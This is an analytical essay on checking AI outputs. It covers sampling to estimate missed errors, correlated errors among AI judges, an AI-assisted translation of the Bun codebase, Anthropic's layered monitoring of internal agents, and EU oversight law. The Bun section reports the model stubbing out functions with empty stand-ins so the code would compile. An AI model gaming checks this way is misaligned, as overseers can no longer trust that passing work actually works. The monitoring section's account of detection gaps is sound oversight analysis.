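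Failed corrections hurt combined review more than missed flags did. Combined review succeeded in 25 jurisdictions when the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, and in 24 when reviewers corrected 60% of flagged errors instead of 80%. The difference is only one jurisdiction, but the reason for it would apply elsewhere. A case with a missed error and no flags stays in the queue for an ordinary search, while any flag, even a false one, removes the case from that queue, whether or not the reviewer fixes the problem. Real errors elsewhere in the case then go unsearched. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though usually at a higher cost.

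None of these accuracy figures comes from testing an AI system on real case files. Chohlas-Wood calls it an open question whether AI can find these errors reliably enough. Combined review stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions under all the assumptions he tried, but how much cheaper varied widely. When he assumed that an ordinary search succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%, the cost ratio fell from about 7 to 2.8. The cost estimates also exclude building the AI system.

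### Sampling the discard pile

Selective review leaves some outputs that nobody has read. Lawyers have long had to decide when it is safe to leave documents unread. In a large US lawsuit, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Reviewers label some documents, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and reviewers read down the ranking until relevant documents become scarce. They then read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate *elusion*, the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

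Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a firm has 500,000 documents. Reviewers read 60,000, find 20,000 relevant ones and discard the other 440,000 unread. They then read a random sample of 1,500 discards and find 6 relevant ones, so the elusion is 0.4%. That suggests the discards contain about 1,760 relevant documents, which puts the review's *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that it found, at about 92% (20,000 out of 21,760).

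An estimate based on only six relevant documents is imprecise. The 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, which corresponds to 650 to 3,800 missed documents and a recall of 84% to 97%. The reviewers could stop if the parties had agreed on a recall of at least 80%. If the parties had agreed on 90%, the point estimate would meet the target but the lower end of the interval would not, so the reviewers would have to read further down the ranking and draw a new sample, or read a larger sample now.

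Low elusion alone doesn't justify stopping. If the same review had found only 1,000 relevant documents, the same sample result of 6 relevant documents in 1,500 unread ones would mean a recall of 36%. For a firm with a pile of unread memos, it is usually more useful to estimate the expected loss from leaving them unread and compare it with the time needed to keep reading.

The test also becomes unreliable if a team repeats it until it passes. Suppose recall is too low, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. A team that runs up to ten independent tests and stops at the first pass has a 40% chance of stopping too early. The team needs to fix the number of tests in advance or make each one stricter.

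Reviewers can miss relevant documents in the sample too, because people are bad at finding rare items. If they spot 70% of the relevant documents in the sample, the 6 they found imply a true count of about 8.6, and the estimate of missed documents rises from 1,760 to about 2,500. A small sample can also leave out the one email that matters more than the other 20,000.

### Correcting a machine's count

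Sometimes a firm needs an accurate overall figure more than it needs every output to be right. An analyst may want to know what share of 10,000 company filings mention a supply problem. A language model can label all of them, though its labels may be biased, and a person can carefully label only a small sample, such as 200. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method introduced in 2023, combines both sets of labels to estimate the share.

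The machine labels N filings, and a person labels a separate random sample of n, which the machine labels as well. Write f for a machine label and Y for a human one, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The estimate is

(average of f over the N filings) + (average of Y − f over the n filings).

The first average uses all the machine's labels, so it includes the machine's bias. The second measures that bias on the items a person has also labeled, and adding it to the first cancels the bias on average.

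Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine marks a supply problem in 54% of the 10,000 filings. In the 200 with human labels, the machine marks a problem nine times where the person does not, and misses one that the person marks. The average of Y − f, the human label minus the machine's, is therefore (1 − 9)/200, or −4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 50%.

The variance of the estimate, which determines its margin of error, is

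Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With human labels alone, the variance of the estimate would be Var(Y)/n. A yes-or-no label that is yes half the time has a variance of 0.25. If the human and automated labels disagree on ten of 200 outputs, Y − f has a variance of about 0.05. When N is very large, the first term almost vanishes, leaving a variance of about 0.05/200, or 0.00025. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 1,000 labels instead of 200, since 0.25/1,000 is also 0.00025.

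The full gain in precision requires many machine labels. With 10,000 of them, the 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 910 human labels would give alone. With 1,000, the equivalent is only 500. For the 10,000 filings, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points, compared with 7 points for the human labels alone.

The correction only works if the human-labelled filings are a random sample of the filings being studied. If the person labelled last year's filings, or picked the short ones, the correction measures the machine's bias on the wrong documents. The human labels must also be right, because the method counts every disagreement as a machine error.

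An AI checker can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the firm wants to measure the error rate of a tool that gets 1% of its outputs wrong. Var(Y) is then only about 0.01. If the checker's labels differ from people's on 5% of outputs, Var(Y − f) is still about 0.05, so using the checker makes the variance about five times as large as ignoring it would. A more flexible version of the method gives the checker's labels a weight between 0 and 1, and here the weight would be near 0. So an AI checker helps a lot with common features of documents but may add nothing to an estimate of rare errors, unless its own errors are even rarer.

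### When two AI reviewers miss the same errors

None of this corrects individual outputs. A firm that wants to correct them without human readers can use AI reviewers, and it can use several so that one may catch errors another misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For a correlation ρ between 0 and 1 in their misses, the share that gets past both is 4% + 16% × ρ.

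Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among AI judges, which are language models that decide which of two answers is better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five fairly small open models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as

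n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which comes to about 3.5 for this panel. Adding judges has a limit, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ. At the same correlation, a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five.

More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge errs on 8% of items, two of these judges would both be wrong on about 5% of items, compared with 0.64% for two independent judges. The second judge would then catch about 40% of the first one's errors instead of 92%. If two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors had the same correlation, both would miss 13% of errors.

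A majority vote of the three judges was right 93.3% of the time, barely more than their individual average of 92%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly worse than the judges' average of 71%.

Mistakes in the reference answers may cause some of this overlap. When a judge disagrees with the reference answer on only 8% of items, a few wrong reference answers would make up a large part of its apparent errors, and every good judge would share them. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the reference answers hardly changed the correlation in their main panel, but those judges already erred much more often.

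Earlier work found the same pattern outside judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs of accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. As a result, the judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against known answers, which is how the 200 human labels were used for the filings.

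Firms sometimes try to save money with a *cascade*, in which a cheap reviewer handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive reviewer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that this gained little. The cheap judge wouldn't pass on errors it was confident about, and doing so would have helped little because the more expensive language models repeated nearly all of them, even when set to think harder.

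Hossain and colleagues found that varying judges' prompt styles didn't help much, as judges with different styles shared about as many errors as judges with the same style. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. But weak judges also add mistakes of their own. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, better than the six leading models alone (90%) but worse than the best three.

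A human reviewer should be a more independent check than a third model, but only if the person forms a separate judgement. In the study Illingworth describes, people caught fewer of an AI's errors with an AI assistant than without one. The radiologists in MASAI did better with AI support, but they examined the images themselves. A person judging an AI answer may have little evidence except another AI's opinion.

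A firm can plant known errors to measure how often its reviewers miss the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted errors, and 15 of those are the same, then 15% of such errors get past both. The firm can then compare that figure with the cost of the second reviewer. As with repeated checks by people, the second reviewer probably catches more of what the first misses if it works from different evidence.

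### A million lines in eleven days

For software, tests can often supply that different evidence, because they run the program and compare the result with the right one. The most ambitious published case so far is Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an AI model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used. He is therefore not a neutral source, but he also describes the failures in detail.

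The new version added about a million lines, and Sumner relied on checks other than reading them all. At an assumed speed of 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of work, to read them once.

Sumner began with a written guide to translating each pattern and a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, then reported about 16,000 errors. The final check was Bun's existing tests, which make well over a million comparisons on a single platform. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner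 merged the new code when every test passed on all six platforms.

The tests were a strong check because their errors were unlikely to match the model's. They already existed, and because they were written in a third language, they could run unchanged on the new version. An AI model that writes both a program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped. He read a lot of the new code beside the old and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences between the two. Checking the reviewers is a sensible use of scarce human time, because a fault in them affects every file.

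Software can pass an automatic check without doing its job. When the model was told to make the code compile, it began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these because it doesn't test whether a function does what it is meant to do. Sumner changed the instructions and had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

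Some errors also got past every check. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which something that worked before the translation broke after it. In one, a step that updated a list was inside a kind of check that Rust removes from finished versions of a program, so it worked in the developers' version but failed in the users' version. In another, the model had left in a temporary value, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. A comment in the code marked the value as temporary, so a person reading that line might well have caught the error.

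Nineteen regressions in a million lines is very few, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. But the count covers less than two months, all before the full release, and includes only regressions that someone noticed. He doesn't report how many errors the AI reviewers found or how many false alarms they raised, so readers can't calculate the reviewers' detection rate. Few other tasks come with a working original and a million ready-made checks. Someone checking an investment memo would have to write the tests first.

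### Watching 30,000 agents

AI companies now face this problem in their own research. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month.

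Anthropic uses selective review in several stages. An automatic monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. Another system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. People see the roughly 50 transcripts with the highest priority.

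So people see one flagged transcript in 2,000. That may be enough if the ranking is good, but people can't judge the ranking from these 50 cases, because all of them come from the top. The rate of blocked decisions also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, since it includes false alarms and excludes misbehavior the monitor missed.

People could check for missed cases by reading a random sample of the transcripts that weren't flagged. If they read 300 of these 99,950 transcripts each week and found none that deserved their attention, the 3/n rule would put the share of missed cases below 1%. That could still mean almost 1,000 missed cases a week, but it would rule out many thousands.

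Sampling is nearly useless for checking the unflagged transcripts. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts the rate of flagged cases at one to two per 1,000. If that rate applies to the same transcripts, the system covers 50 to 100 million a week. Showing that fewer than one in 100,000 contains a serious problem would require reading 300,000 without finding any such problem. At 5 minutes each, a figure assumed for illustration, that would take 25,000 hours, and the unflagged transcripts could still contain hundreds of serious problems a week. Correcting an AI reviewer's count with human labels would hardly help either, because the reviewer's own mistakes would far outnumber cases of misconduct this rare.

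Planting known cases is more practical. If people wrote 300 transcripts of agents committing one kind of misconduct, mixed them in with the real ones and found that the monitor flagged every one they had planted, they could be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of misconduct of that kind. They would need a separate set for each kind, and they could test only for kinds they had thought of. If the monitor and the agents run on related models, they may share blind spots, so it would be risky to have another such model write the cases.

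## Who does the checking, and what makes them do it well?

In Lijo's model of review, the reviewer cares about the firm's loss as much as about their own time. Most employees have less at stake. An analyst who skips a check saves an hour, while the firm bears most of the loss if a wrong figure gets through. Even a reviewer who wants to check well needs skill and time, and AI can leave reviewers with less of both.

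### When skipping the check pays

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker whose interests differ from the employer's. The worker chooses the probability x of giving a task to an AI tool, and the effort s, between 0 and 1, to spend on checking the result. The worker succeeds by hand with probability p_w, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a. If the AI is wrong, the worker notices with probability φ(s), which is the detection rate, and then redoes the task by hand. The chance of success is

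P = (1 − x)p_w + x[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w].

The first term covers work done by hand. The bracket covers the two ways a delegated task can succeed: either the AI gets it right, or the worker notices the error and redoes the task correctly. The worker's cost is

K = (1 − x)C_w + x[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w],

where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. The worker gains b from a success and loses ℓ from a failure, so their utility is bP − ℓ(1 − P) − K. The institution's utility has the same form, but it has more to gain and lose, and it counts only part of the worker's cost.

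Workers differ in *execution efficiency*, β, which lowers the cost of working by hand, and *verification reliability*, α, which raises the share of errors that a given effort finds. In the paper's default example, working by hand costs C_w = 5(1 − β), checking with effort s costs C_v(s) = s, and the share of errors found is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). A worker with a reliability of 0.5 who makes a full effort therefore finds half of the errors. People succeed 75% of the time, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time at no cost. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and counts 30% of the worker's cost. Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the effects visible, not to describe a real workplace.

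Take a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, for whom doing the task by hand subtracts 2.5 from utility. Working by hand gives the worker a utility of 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0, and delegating without checking gives 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. The worker therefore gains 1.1 by delegating without checking, but the institution loses 1.85, as its utility falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and noticing an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker. The first unit of effort finds errors at a rate of 2α, so it brings in 0.35 × 8 × 2α = 5.6α and costs 1. The worker therefore gains from checking only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. The table shows the worker's best choice at several levels of reliability.

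| Workflow the worker chooses | Checking effort | Success rate | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, before AI | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI, reliability below 0.18 | 0 | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, reliability 0.25 | 0.37 | 69% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| AI, reliability 0.5 | 0.67 | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| AI, reliability 1 | 0.68 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The institution does better than it did before AI only when reliability is above about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the worker checks and a manager can see this happening, but the institution would still be better off without the tool.

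Low effort is part of the problem in that range. If the worker with a reliability of 0.25 raised their effort from 0.37 to full, the institution's utility would rise by 0.98, to slightly above its level before AI, and the worker would lose only 0.13. A bonus of 0.14 for a full check would therefore persuade the worker and cost the institution far less than it gained, if the institution could tell a full check from a partial one.

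### Small differences, abrupt changes

For any fixed checking effort, the worker's utility is a straight line in x, the amount of work delegated. The worker delegates everything if the line slopes up and nothing if it slopes down. A small difference in ability can therefore switch the worker from one extreme to the other if it changes the sign of the slope.

With the default numbers, better checking ability causes such a jump only in workers with an efficiency above 0.72, who would rather work by hand than delegate without checking. The worker with an efficiency of 0.5 already delegates, so their checking effort rises smoothly from zero as reliability passes 0.18. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 does everything by hand until reliability reaches about 0.35, then delegates everything and puts an effort of 0.75 into checking. At that point the institution's utility drops from 7.2 to 7.0,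 because the worker starts delegating before they can check the tool well enough for the institution to benefit.

Improving the tool can have a similar effect. Suppose the worker with an efficiency of 0.8 has a reliability of only 0.1, and the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker now gets 3.8 from delegating without checking and 3.5 from working by hand, so they switch to delegating. The institution's utility then falls from 7.2 to 6.2. If the worker wrongly believes the AI has improved, it falls to 4.9.

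The tool also changes which workers the institution wants. Suppose the institution requires a utility of at least 6.4. The worker with an efficiency of 0.5 qualified before AI, with 6.75, but no longer does if their reliability is below 0.18. A slower worker, with an efficiency of 0.2, produced only 6.3 by hand but now produces about 7.3 if their reliability is 0.6. A firm that still promotes people for how fast they work by hand may be promoting the wrong ones.

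Real behaviour is probably less abrupt. When Huang and colleagues added a small cost that rises with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work and the jump became a steep slope. The model is also limited to one person doing one task, with fixed checking ability and no false alarms, so a check can never spoil a correct output.

The paper's data illustration is too small to test any of this. It uses one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-rays and counts a case as a success only if the diagnosis matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. But 39.5% is 15 cases and 36.8% is 14, so the estimate depends on a difference of one X-ray, and one more success with AI would have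 doubled it.

The way Huang and colleagues prepared the data also favours the model. They left out cases in which the clinician appeared to override a correct AI answer. The clinician took longer with AI than without it, but after the researchers subtracted an estimate of the time spent entering results, assisted work appeared to take about a third less time. They describe the exercise as a way to map data onto the model's parameters, not as a validation.

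### Where future reviewers come from

A firm could avoid many of these problems by hiring people who are good at checking. The central worry in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) is that such people will become scarce. Senior reviewers learned their trade by doing routine work as juniors. If AI takes over the routine work, firms save money now but stop producing the reviewers they will need later. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop".

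Its equation for the change in expertise E over time is

dE/dt = δ · T_e^γ · (T_m + σT_sim)^(1−γ) − λE.

Here T_e is time spent in education, T_m time spent on routine work, and T_sim time spent practising in simulations. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulations are, γ measures how much theory matters compared with practice, δ sets the overall rate of learning, and λ is the rate at which expertise fades.

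Suppose, with invented numbers, that theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and that juniors do a quarter of the routine work they used to do. Long-run expertise would then fall by half, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The paper also assumes that the cost of a human check is inversely proportional to expertise, so each check would cost twice as much. For the 20-minute check that finds 80% of errors, the break-even error rate would rise from 4.5% to about 9%. Firms would then have good reason to stop checking tools with error rates between those two figures, which are worth checking today.

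The decline would be slow at first. If expertise fades by 10% a year and nobody replaces it, half is left after about seven years. A firm that stopped training juniors this year could report several years of savings before its reviewing got noticeably worse.

Much of this conclusion follows from the form of the equation. It multiplies education by practice, so a person with no practice gains no expertise, however long they study. The equation also leaves out anything people learn by reviewing. An analyst who traces a wrong figure to its source may learn a lot about how retailers report sales, perhaps more than from typing the figure into another memo. Bainbridge, however, argued that people who monitor control rooms get the knowledge they need from doing the work by hand.

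There is some evidence that entry-level work is shrinking. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray's article for MIT's business school, cites a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The figure comes from research that Catalini and colleagues cite, and their paper describes a structural decline in demand for entry-level workers in such jobs. This supports the first half of the argument, that juniors are getting less of this work, although employers can cut junior hiring for reasons other than AI.

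The second half of the claim, that reviewing skill declines as a result, needs different evidence, because job counts don't measure how well people check. A firm could test it by giving the same planted errors to two groups of recruits, one that spent its first year writing memos by hand and one that spent it approving drafts. Newman and colleagues come closest to such evidence. They found that most developers felt their exchanges with authors had become less like mentoring. That suggests less teaching, which may or may not lead to worse reviewers.

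Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as the remedy. For the analyst's trainees, this could mean writing memos on old filings and comparing them with corrected versions. If simulation teaches half as much per hour as real work, trainees need twice as many hours of it. Someone also has to pay for simulated practice, whereas routine work used to pay for itself while it taught people. A firm that pays for the practice may lose the trainee to a competitor, so firms will probably provide too little of it.

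Experts also face what the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". When they correct an output, the correction can become training data that helps the next model do without them. If experts held back for this reason, fewer would be available to check, but the paper expects them to cooperate because a rival will sell the same knowledge if they don't. If the corrections do improve the tool, checking now also reduces the checking needed later, and fewer reviewers may be enough.

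### Too much to review

The reviewers that firms already have may be overloaded. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, based on an industry panel at a New Zealand university, Tate and Yang distinguish "creators", who prompt AI tools to write reports, from "reviewers", who are experts in the subject. Creators used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft, but now they do less than 20% and reviewers do the rest. A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even in a field they don't know, and the reviewer then spends hours correcting and rewriting it.

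These percentages don't show how much longer reviewers are working. Suppose a report used to take 32 hours to write and 8 to review. If writing now takes 2 hours and reviewing still takes 8, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 80% although the amount of reviewing is the same. Reviewers' work increases when drafts are worse than before, or when creators use the time they save to produce more of them. Tate and Yang report both, but they rely on what panellists and organisations told them and have no time records.

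Managers can add to reviewers' load by assuming that whatever the creator saves, the firm saves too. One senior manager told Tate and Yang of a goal to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If output stayed the same, each remaining engineer would be responsible for four times as much of it. Some reviewers cope by deciding to "let it go", like the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey who reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

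According to Tate and Yang, overloaded experts also burn out and leave. If less experienced colleagues replace them, and those colleagues trust AI text more readily, approvals will speed up. This could look like an improvement on a manager's dashboard, because the queue gets shorter and nobody counts the errors that get through.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. A tool that ranks job applicants falls within these categories, but an investment memo probably doesn't.

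The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

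- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Two independent checks can catch many more errors than one, so the waiver removes the article's strongest protection from some of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

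These duties don't apply yet. The EU has delayed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which is now in force, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission's page shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

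The article requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it sets no minimum detection rate or time per case. A vendor could give recruiters a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and an employer could still ask each recruiter to approve 200 rankings a day. Another article, 26(2), requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether "support" includes enough time to review each ranking may matter more for recruiters than anything the vendor does.

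*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the uneven split of responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. The provider has to make people aware of automation bias, but the bias depends on working conditions as well as design, and the provider has little control over those conditions, such as how many other tasks a person has.

### Can oversight rules protect bad tools?

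Green (2021), the best-known critic of rules requiring human oversight, thinks they can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that a person have discretion over the final decision, and some require "meaningful" oversight by a person who understands the tool and considers all relevant information.

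Green argues that none of the policies requiring human oversight works reliably. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone press a button. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode a risk-assessment tool, mostly to detain people it had recommended for release. Green also found that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight, and he cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more and training failed to remove automation bias.

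His second claim follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes it does, it makes a flawed tool seem safe to adopt. It also shifts the blame for errors from the officials who bought the tool to the employees who use it. Laws that require such oversight therefore create Woods's double bind.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and were given a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that if judges may use a score only when it makes no difference, they have no reason to use it. If it does make a difference, the safeguard depends on judges knowing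 when to ignore it, and he sees little evidence that they do.

One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, and intentions that fit the role. It finds these conditions reflected in the Act, and suggests that the Act's large fines give people a reason to comply. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker who delegates without checking can change the outcome but lacks a sufficient reason to check. A fine on the employer would help only if the employer gave the worker such a reason, for example by allowing time for checks.

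A second reply is that the Act does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. This answers part of Green's complaint about tools that are lawful merely because a person is present. The other requirements don't help, though, if regulators or buyers assume that the person will catch whatever those requirements miss.

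Green's evidence also comes largely from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't look up the answer the way an analyst can look up a sales figure. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was much quicker than doing the task. Green also mentions an exception, a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. His conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too broad, though it looks sound for the courts and police forces that concern him most.

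He proposes keeping human oversight but requiring an agency to show in writing that a tool suits the decision and that its planned form of oversight works, and then to get public approval before using the tool. A firm could do the first part itself by measuring its reviewers' detection rate before it buys the tool, which would cost little compared with learning afterwards that they miss its errors.

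### Time, authority, planted errors and rewards

The evidence for protected review time, meaning hours that other work can't take, is mostly indirect. At the company that He and colleagues studied, careful review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which suggests that limiting volume would help more than telling reviewers to be careful. Slowing responses was one of the remedies that failed to improve detection in Wolfe's search experiments, so telling people to slow down does not seem to be enough. Extra time is much more useful when reviewers need it to open a source than when they spend it looking at the same page.

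A time limit can also backfire. When Huang and colleagues add a limit on workers' time or attention to their model, some workers who would have done the task by hand have to delegate it because they no longer have the capacity to do it themselves. The same limit can prevent them from checking the output thoroughly. A manager who cuts the time for manual work to protect review time may therefore end up with more output to review.

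A reviewer who lacks the authority to reject an output can't stop errors. But the judges and police officers Green describes had that authority, and it didn't make their decisions good. He also describes official guidance that treats a decision as automated if people agree with the machine too often. This test would work poorly for an accurate tool. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers reject 5% of its outputs because their firm expects them to, at least four in five rejections will be mistakes.

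Whether people check also depends on who has to redo a rejected output. In the default example, the worker who finds an error must redo the task, which costs 2.5. If a colleague did the rework instead, the worker with an efficiency of 0.5 would start to check at a reliability of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. The firm would still pay for the rework, but finding an error would no longer create more work for the reviewer. Where people pass poor work on to colleagues, sending a bad draft back to the person who generated it would also give that person a reason to read it first.

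The evidence for planting errors is stronger when the aim is to measure reviewers' detection rates than when it is to improve them. Planted errors directly measured how many cancers radiologists missed in the clinic, but attempts to use them to improve detection had mixed results. Measuring detection this way also takes many outputs. If a firm plants 50 errors and its reviewers find 70% of them, the estimated detection rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Keeping those 50 errors to 2% of outputs would require 2,500 outputs, or more than 20 years of work for the analyst with 120 memos a year. Small teams would have to pool their results, and every team needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss.

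Rewards have been tested directly at least once, in the maze study, where a larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance. Huang and colleagues also model a payment of 0.2 per unit of checking effort. For the worker with an efficiency of 0.5, the payment lowers both the reliability at which checking starts (from 0.18 to 0.14) and the reliability at which the institution gains (from 0.37 to 0.33). The improvement is modest because the institution also pays for checking that the worker would have done anyway.

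Fahn and Li argue in an opinion article that firms should reward people for finding errors instead of for how much they produce, and should count catching subtle errors toward promotion. They point to Deloitte Australia, which in October 2025 agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report with apparent AI errors, including citations of papers that don't exist. The case shows that missed errors can cost a firm money, but it doesn't show that rewarding reviewers would have led them to catch the errors.

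Paying reviewers for each warning would be a mistake because they could earn more by flagging everything. Suppose a tool makes errors in 10 of 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer finds 7 of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. The firm would pay for 7 real errors and about 50 false alarms. Paying only for confirmed errors avoids this, but a careful reviewer of a good tool could then go months without a reward. If the firm planted errors in the outputs, it could reward careful checking even when the tool had made no mistakes. It could also tell whether a reviewer who reports no errors in the tool's own work is missing them or has none to find.
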